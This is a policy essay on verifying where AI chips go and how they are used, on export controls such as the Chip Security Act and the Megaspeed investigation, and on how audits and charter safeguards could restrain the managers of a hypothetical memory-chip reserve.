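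The US Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

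The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This might not require new technology. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of the chips, as alternatives to locating chips by signal delay. If the final text is equally flexible, the owner of an offline data centre could comply by letting auditors count the chips.

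Supporters see location checks as a way to find smuggling without collecting customers' data. CSIS is more doubtful and would rather put the effort into investigators. It warns that a chip that reports to an American server may drive buyers to other suppliers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in a chip it had designed for China, though Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. An international scheme might reduce this suspicion by letting several countries run the timing servers and inspect the code. But a government that expected to be refused chips would still have little reason to welcome a device that helped enforce the refusal.

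### What can be checked about use

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a chip in Singapore may be serving a local university or a Chinese military contractor. Use is easiest to check for ordinary memory, because a module installed in a ventilator is being used as the hospital promised. It is harder to check for accelerators, which can switch from medical research to something else in seconds.

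Inspectors can first check whether the declared work fits the amount of computing power used. A small biology laboratory that uses as much as a large AI company deserves a closer look. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak because a determined buyer can set up a front company in a more plausible business.

Cloud companies can also report how much computing each customer used. They can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed actually used and the number of seconds. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed for 30 days do about 10^24 operations. If a cloud company cannot measure the share and assumes 40 percent when it was 60, its estimate will be a third too low. A customer can stay under a limit by spreading its work over several cloud companies, unless the companies compare their records.

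These totals do not show what the computing was for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter method, which resembles a material balance but tracks chip time. A data centre with 1,000 accelerators has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator declares how they were used, and inspectors verify as much as they can. If they confirm 700,000, the other 20,000 would be enough to run every chip for 20 hours on something else. That is too little for a very large training run, so the gap might be acceptable under a treaty that bans only such runs, but not under the rules of a reserve that forbids the owner to sell any computing time.

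To verify a declaration, inspectors could repeat a random part of the work and check whether they get the same result. They would need the customer's code and data, which may be its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors but only three include repeating declared work.

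Less intrusive methods are at an earlier stage. Inspectors might recognise the type of work from a chip's power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if the owner is trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips in a large training run must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions in text, so a group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could still serve users but would be of little help in a large training run. The limit alone would not show inspectors what the owner is using the chips for.

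Another idea is to put a secure processor beside each accelerator, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor would compare the accelerator's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 list of methods that could be ready within about a year included none that examines what a chip computes.

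Access to people and buildings can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well, because employees often know what their data centre is being used for. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. That might suit a treaty to slow AI, but in a scheme to relieve a shortage it would waste chips that others were waiting for.

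Many allocation rules could be checked without intrusive audits. If a reserve gives accelerators to a university on condition that it keeps them in its own building, inspectors need only count them and confirm that they are the ones the university received. Conditions on use require more intrusive audits, so the people who write a rule also decide how much of a recipient's business an inspector may see.

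### Testing a rule without publishing the orders

An auditor checking whether chips were shared out correctly needs to see every buyer's order, but buyers may not want rivals or suppliers to see their orders. A hash function partly solves this by turning a record of any length into a short string of characters. The same record always produces the same string, changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and nobody can practically work out the record from the string.

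Suppose a reserve has 100 chips to divide in proportion to orders of 60, 50 and 40. It publishes a hash of each order before deciding anything, then allocates 40, 33 and 27 chips. Afterwards it shows the orders to a neutral checker, who recalculates the hashes and confirms that they match the published ones. If an official had changed a friend's order from 40 to 80 after the deadline, the hash would no longer match. The checker then applies the rule, compares the result with the shipping records, and publishes only whether the reserve followed its rule.

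Each order also needs a long random number attached before hashing. Without one, a rival could hash every possible order from one chip to a million and see which result matched the published string.

If there are many orders, the reserve can combine their hashes in pairs and keep combining the results in pairs until one hash remains. It must publish this final hash where everyone can see it, because otherwise it could show different buyers different final hashes. A buyer then needs only about 20 intermediate hashes to confirm that its order is included among a million others.

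Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced form of cryptography, could let the reserve prove that its allocation followed the rule without showing the orders even to the checker. Some digital currencies already use such proofs, but nobody appears to have used them to allocate chips.

The allocation itself reveals some information. A buyer that ordered 60 chips and received 50 of the 100 available can work out that orders totaled 120. If there was only one other buyer, it knows that this rival also ordered 60. With hundreds of buyers, it would learn only the total, which matters much less.

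These checks don't show whether the records were true when they were made. If a hospital orders memory for 500 ventilators but owns only 50, the false order will still match its hash. The checker also wouldn't detect that two buyers were the same company, or that an official had privately told a favoured buyer what to ask for. An order that the reserve refused to accept would never enter the record, so others would learn of it only if the buyer complained. Inspectors would still have to visit some of the hospitals and count the ventilators.

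### The Megaspeed investigation

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the case shows how long it can take to reach a finding. The American non-profit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to the company, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The US Commerce and Justice departments published their account in a joint statement on 17 November 2026.

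| Date | What happened, according to the two departments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring finds suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | American agents and Singaporean police carry out a check on site and interview the chief executive |
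| Later, with no date given | The Justice Department takes over the lead in the criminal investigation |

Business Today notes in *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* that the statement did not announce charges against the company or its chief executive. At least 22 months had passed since the investigation began, long enough for an accelerator to lose much of its value and do most of the work its buyer wanted it for.

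Investigators were not necessarily careless, since they had to trace sales through intermediaries in several countries, and a criminal case requires much stronger evidence than a suspicion. The two departments also pointed to 17 people charged in six other smuggling investigations. But the Commerce Department could have restricted sales to Megaspeed before anyone proved a crime by adding it to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that the department had not done so and that the statement did not explain why. RedState is a partisan outlet, but it quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department.

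In the meantime, the main restraint was Nvidia's own refusal to sell to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after that, and has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. A registry of chips and their owners could have provided part of the answer within days, if resellers had reported their sales honestly.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed and said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. If the count was complete, it is good evidence that the chips had not left the buildings, but not of who was using them. Their use matters because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad fairly freely until the export rule of November 2026. Nvidia was also not a neutral counter, because it made its money by selling the chips.

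Better technology would have done more to improve the count than to shorten the delay between the warnings and a decision. A sharing scheme could set a deadline for that decision in advance. For example, it might stop new deliveries to a suspected recipient for 60 days, let the recipient keep the chips it already had, and resume deliveries unless inspectors had found evidence by then. An innocent company would lose two months' supply, which could be ruinous in a shortage, so it would need a quick way to appeal.

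## Checking the allocator: what audits can and cannot restrain

An allocator that inspects its recipients to catch smugglers also learns which of them are about to run out of chips. If inspectors report that a member's telephone network has three weeks of spare memory left, the reserve's managers know when a refusal would hurt most. The member knows nothing comparable about the reserve, and each further inspection of recipients widens that gap unless someone also inspects the reserve.

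### Power at the centre of a network

Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". Networks of finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

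The government needs suitable laws and agencies too. The United States has watched internet traffic on a huge scale but has rarely cut anyone off, partly because it had few legal ways to make internet companies do it.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it as a cooperative in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions.

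In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy in Virginia, and it secretly supplied the Treasury with data for years. In 2012, after American pressure, EU rules made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. When the United States threatened sanctions over Iran again in 2018, SWIFT cut off important Iranian institutions even though the EU opposed it.

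The same could happen to a chip reserve. Its founders might collect stock figures and customer lists only to prevent hoarding, and years later the host country's government could demand the data. The reserve's own rules would not stop a subpoena, and if the subpoena was secret, the auditors might never learn of it.

SWIFT's history also suggests that a successful complaint about access can deepen dependence on the hub. SWIFT refused to admit La Poste, the French post office, saying it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open up access. According to Farrell and Newman, more institutions then joined and came to rely on it.

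Critics think the theory exaggerates what a hub can achieve. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that commentators now describe almost anything as a weapon. He argues that holding a hub makes governments more likely to try coercion but does not guarantee that it works. American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had not won concessions, although related penalties did work against European allies. Targets also adapt. China withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, which in the long run weakened its ability to coerce anyone that way. In another essay, he adds that governments can make great-power conflict more likely by treating trade as a threat.

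Farrell and Newman accept some of these limits. They say the oil market has too many sellers to offer a single point of control, and that a government that overuses a hub gives others a reason to build another. But building one takes time, and coercion can do harm even when it fails, as when a hospital goes without memory chips for six months and the government that withheld them gains nothing.

Fuller (2024), in *Technology and Economic Statecraft*, argues that the theory works well for information networks but less well for physical goods, where power comes from controlling an input that others cannot do without. Memory chips are such an input. A payments network becomes more useful to a bank as other banks join, but a hospital gains little when other hospitals draw on the same stock of chips, and it is worse off in a shortage. A chip reserve would therefore have little of the network effect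 that draws banks to SWIFT. Its power would depend on how much of the supply it held and on whether chipmakers would sell to a country it had refused.

Drezner also explains why members join a hub without seeing the danger. US Treasury officials at first resisted using the financial system for sanctions, and long restraint reassures other members. Countries are warier of networks that governments build, such as Russia's gas pipelines. The founders of a chip reserve should therefore expect awkward questions at the start, when restraints are also easiest to obtain because prospective members can still refuse to join.

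### Field experiments on audits

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits restrain officials in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to build a road with a public grant of around $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. After the grants were awarded but before building began, some villages, which Olken chose at random, were told that auditors would certainly come.

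Olken measured theft indirectly, because thieves do not record what they take. After the roads were finished, engineers dug holes in them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and his team asked about local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with the spending the village had reported. He also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost in honest construction.

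About 28 percent of the spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19 percent in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction vary with the statistical method, and Olken puts it at about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30 percent of the missing spending.

Fear of the audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections. Villages the auditors visited during construction did no better than villages still awaiting a visit. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The effect was largest where the village head faced an election within two years. The estimates suggest that only about 6 percent went missing in those villages.

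Some officials apparently switched to a benefit auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken cannot rule out an innocent explanation, such as relatives being more reliable workers. Still, if a chip reserve's auditors checked only quantities, its officials could favour friends with earlier deliveries or newer chips.

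Olken also tested oversight by the villagers themselves, having hundreds of invitations sent out for the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the total amount missing barely changed. Less of the wage money disappeared, while losses of materials stayed about the same. He suggests that workers had a personal reason to check their own pay, whereas good gravel benefited everyone, so nobody in particular checked it. Members of a chip reserve would probably do the same, each counting its own delivery and leaving others to check whether the reserve was running up debts. A professional auditor should therefore check for those debts first.

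Brazil has audited local governments on a larger scale. Starting in 2003, federal officials chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 well-paid auditors to each for a week or two to check how it had used federal money. By February 2015 they had audited 1,949 municipalities, many of them more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities facing their first audit with those audited before, and found that corruption was about 8 percent lower in the second group.

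This 8 percent is a smaller effect than Olken's 8 percentage points. Auditors found that about 30 percent of the Brazilian funds they checked had been diverted. A cut of 8 percent would reduce that to 27.6 percent, while a cut of 8 percentage points would reduce it to 22 percent. The Brazilian study also leaves out any deterrent effect that the lotteries had on all municipalities. Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so the difference between them reflects what mayors learned from a past one.

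Avis and colleagues estimate that the fear of legal consequences explains 72 percent of the reduction in corruption. A past audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 percent more likely. News of audits also spread, and in places with local media, having one more neighbour audited reduced corruption by 7.5 percent.

The audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, though. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that they were effective at removing corrupt politicians but did little to change how bureaucrats behaved. Similarly, if the head of a chip reserve were dismissed after a bad audit, its staff might still treat applicants as before.

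### Why strategic decisions are harder to deter

The legal threat that accounted for most of the audits' effect in Brazil would be largely missing from an international reserve, because no police force has authority over the governments that own it. A mayor who steals federal money has prosecutors above him who want to catch him, but an official who withholds chips to win a trade dispute may be following their government's instructions, and may be promoted for it.

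Suppose a village official can steal $1,000, and getting caught would cost him $10,000. If the chance of getting caught is 4 percent, the expected penalty is $400, so he gains by stealing. Raising the chance to 20 percent makes the expected penalty $2,000, and he is better off honest. Now suppose a government can win a trade concession worth $500 million by delaying a rival's chips, and a critical audit would cost it $50 million in lost goodwill. It would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still gain $450 million.

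A theft can be hidden from everyone, but a threat works only if its target knows about it, so an audit that reveals the threat tells the target nothing new. Auditors also can't measure an official's reasons for turning down a request the way Olken's engineers could measure the gravel in a road.

Audits might still discourage some strategic abuse. Governments often want to hide it from third countries, and a published finding would make it easier for the other members to object together. This seems plausible, but neither the Indonesian nor the Brazilian study tested it.

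### Audits as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a broader doubt in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that audits had spread through British public life, and that they often checked whether an organisation had internal controls instead of whether it did its job well. Such audits can reassure people and generate paperwork without revealing much, and people may rearrange their work to make it easy to audit. A chip reserve could pass such an audit by having a well-written appeals procedure, even if no applicant had ever won an appeal.

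The Indonesian audits partly support his view. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, and 38 percent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Little of this would have proved theft in court. Olken thinks this may help explain why almost 20 percent of the money still went missing in villages that knew they would be audited.

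But villages that the auditors scored higher on administration had less money missing, by 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores typically varied). The audits also reduced losses, despite their attention to procedure. This experiment with village roads is evidence against the idea that procedural audits are useless, though it can't settle an argument about the habits of a whole society.

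Power's criticism applies most strongly to auditors who check only procedures. A reserve's auditors could also pick shipments at random and trace them from the warehouse to the user. They could contact applicants who received nothing, since the reserve's own files are likely to contain the least information about the cases that reflect worst on it.

### Guardrails for control over computing power

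Sastry and colleagues, who described the compute reserve, recommend five guardrails for any policy that governs AI through its chips:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not for AI. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022.
- Protect privacy, for example by checking the identity only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of computing.
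- Impose controls in advance only where the harm would be too great to put right afterwards.
- Review the controls at least once a year, because the technology changes quickly.
- Write safeguards into law where possible. These would limit what officials may control and what information they may demand, and would include court review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

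Sastry and colleagues want to leave chips like ordinary memory out of AI controls. By their reasoning, a reserve of ordinary memory should not make access depend on a country's AI policy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would break this rule because it could restrict non-members' access to ordinary memory.

They also warn that collections of information about computing attract people who want to misuse them, and that powerful companies may try to capture the regulator. An audit can therefore create new risks. Most of their legal safeguards assume a country with courts and a legislature. An international reserve has neither, so its members would have to write substitutes into its charter.

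### Eight safeguards

The table matches eight possible safeguards to the signs of control. The last column lists what an audit cannot supply.

| Safeguard | Sign of control it addresses | What an audit can check | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | Unrelated conduct | Whether shares match the formula | Agreement on a fair formula |
| Written release triggers | Unrelated conduct, outlasting the shortage | Whether the figures met the trigger | Figures from outside the reserve |
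| Reasons for refusals | Unrelated conduct, no check | Whether similar applicants got similar answers | A legal duty to explain |
| Auditors from several members | No check | Little, since auditors cannot judge themselves | Guaranteed access and funding |
| Appeal | No appeal | Whether rulings came on time and took effect | A panel with binding powers |
| End date | Outlasting the shortage | Whether the reserve acted after the date | Powers that lapse automatically |
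| Freedom to buy elsewhere | Main or only route | How much each member gets from the reserve | Rival suppliers |
| Limits on data | Unrelated conduct | Who opened which records | Legal protection from outside demands |

A published formula is the easiest to audit because anyone with the inputs can recalculate the shares. Officials who want discretion will therefore seek it in the inputs, much as governments could through the unchecked defence claims they made to the International Materials Conference.

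Release triggers work best when they rely on a number that the reserve's managers do not produce. They should also specify when releases stop, so that the managers cannot close the reserve whenever they like.

Written reasons let auditors compare cases. Suppose a reserve approves nine of ten requests from its host country's allies and three of ten similar requests from other countries. If alliances made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the allies would occur only about 1 percent of the time. But if each group made only three requests, and the reserve approved all three from allies and one from the others, that result would occur by chance 20 percent of the time. A small reserve may make too few decisions for an auditor to detect bias from the pattern.

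Auditors need protection from pressure. Brazil sent its auditors in teams, paid them well and used a lottery to decide where they went, which made them harder to bribe or influence. A reserve could draw its auditors' home countries by lot each year, and always include one that depends heavily on the reserve. Some auditors may still protect their own governments, so each should be free to publish a dissent.

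Appeals have to be resolved far more quickly than the European Community's complaint about Japanese chip exports was. A panel could order the reserve to deliver the chips first and argue its case afterwards. Memory chips of the same type are interchangeable, so a recipient that lost its case could return the same number of chips later.

Whether emergency powers end on schedule depends on what happens if members cannot agree. Suppose a reserve has ten members and decisions need seven votes. Any four members can end the powers by refusing to renew them if they lapse by default, but if the powers continue until members vote to stop them, any four can keep them in force indefinitely.

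Freedom to buy elsewhere is the safeguard that audits can do least to provide. An auditor can report that a country gets 60 percent of its memory from the reserve, but can't give the country another supplier. A charter can help by banning exclusive contracts and limiting the reserve's size. The compute reserve could not allow buying elsewhere without defeating its purpose, so it would have to rely more on the other safeguards.

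Audits can only partly verify that limits on data are followed. A log shows who opened a file but not what that person later told a government. Members could sign a treaty that protects the records from subpoenas, and keep every copy in countries that respect it. Keeping fewer records would be safer still. Once inspectors have confirmed that a hospital installed its chips, they could delete the details so that nobody could demand them later.

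### A memory reserve put to the test

Suppose ten countries set up a reserve of ordinary memory with this charter:

1. The reserve serves hospitals, emergency services and telephone networks.
2. An emergency begins when deliveries of memory to these services stay below 85 percent of the previous year's level for two months. It lasts six months. Seven members can vote to renew it, but only while deliveries are below 95 percent of that level.
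3. During an emergency, each member gets a share of the released chips that matches its share of these services' past use. Inspectors may examine all the memory that recipients buy, including private purchases.
4. The manager may refuse a member only if inspectors have found diversion, and must give written reasons within five days.
5. An independent panel decides appeals within 14 days, and the warehouses must obey it.
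6. Auditors from three members, drawn by lot, may see all stocks, contracts, debts and messages, and publish what they find.
7. Members may buy memory from anyone.
8. Nobody may use inspection records for any other purpose.

In an emergency, the reserve releases 10 million chips. Country D should get 8 percent, or 800,000. Country D is in a fishing dispute with Country H, where the main warehouse stands. The manager, a former official of Country H, refuses D's request, citing "suspected diversion".

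The auditors would see that D was due 800,000 chips and received none, and that the inspectors' file contained no finding against it. That would be enough to prove a breach, because the charter allows refusal only after a finding. The auditors would not need to discover the motive, which they might never do if Country H had applied pressure by telephone. The panel could then order the warehouse to ship the chips.

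Country H could respond by denying the shipment an export licence. The reserve would then be following its charter, but D would still have no memory chips. The auditors could report this, but only Country H could lift the ban. If the reserve also kept chips in other countries, the manager could supply D from there. That would protect D better than a second audit, though the reserve would have to pay for more warehouses.

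A year later, deliveries have recovered to 97 percent of their old level. Seven members still want cheap chips from the reserve, and some also like what they learn about their neighbours' companies from the emergency inspections. They vote to renew the emergency. The auditors compare the figures with the charter and report that the vote is invalid, and the panel tells the warehouses to stop.

The same seven members then decide that "telephone networks" include the data centres that handle calls. Suppose the original services used 80 units of memory in the base year and the data centres used 20. The original services now receive 97 percent of their 80 units, or 77.6, and the data centres receive 72 percent of their 20, or 14.4. Together they get 92 of the 100 units, which is below the limit, so the emergency can continue.

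Every figure is accurate. The auditors could publish the result under both definitions, which would embarrass the seven members but not stop them. The panel could overturn the change only if the charter barred members from altering definitions during an emergency. Without such a clause, the other three members would have to accept the inspections or leave, and they could realistically leave only if they could get enough memory from ordinary suppliers.

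In the last test, the reserve's largest contributor demands its 2.5 million chips first. It pays 40 percent of the budget and is due 25 percent of the chips. The warehouses can ship a million chips a week, so nobody else would receive any for two and a half weeks. Under proportional deliveries, D would have received 80,000 chips a week from the start.

Auditors who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong, because everyone would eventually get the right number of chips. Auditors who checked the dates would notice the delay, but this charter does not specify the order of deliveries. Members could fix this by requiring every shipment to follow the formula. The contributor could then threaten to withhold its 40 percent of the budget, which no audit can replace. Members could reduce that risk by paying years in advance, as donors to the IAEA's fuel bank did, or by limiting how much of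 the budget any one of them provides.

The other members might still give in, and they might be right to, since a reserve that serves its main funder first could help them more than one that has run out of money. The contributor also has a reasonable argument, because people who buy more insurance usually get more cover. The charter could let any member buy earlier delivery before an emergency, at a published price. Poorer countries would probably be further back in the queue, but they would know their position in advance, and the auditors could check that nobody had moved ahead without paying.
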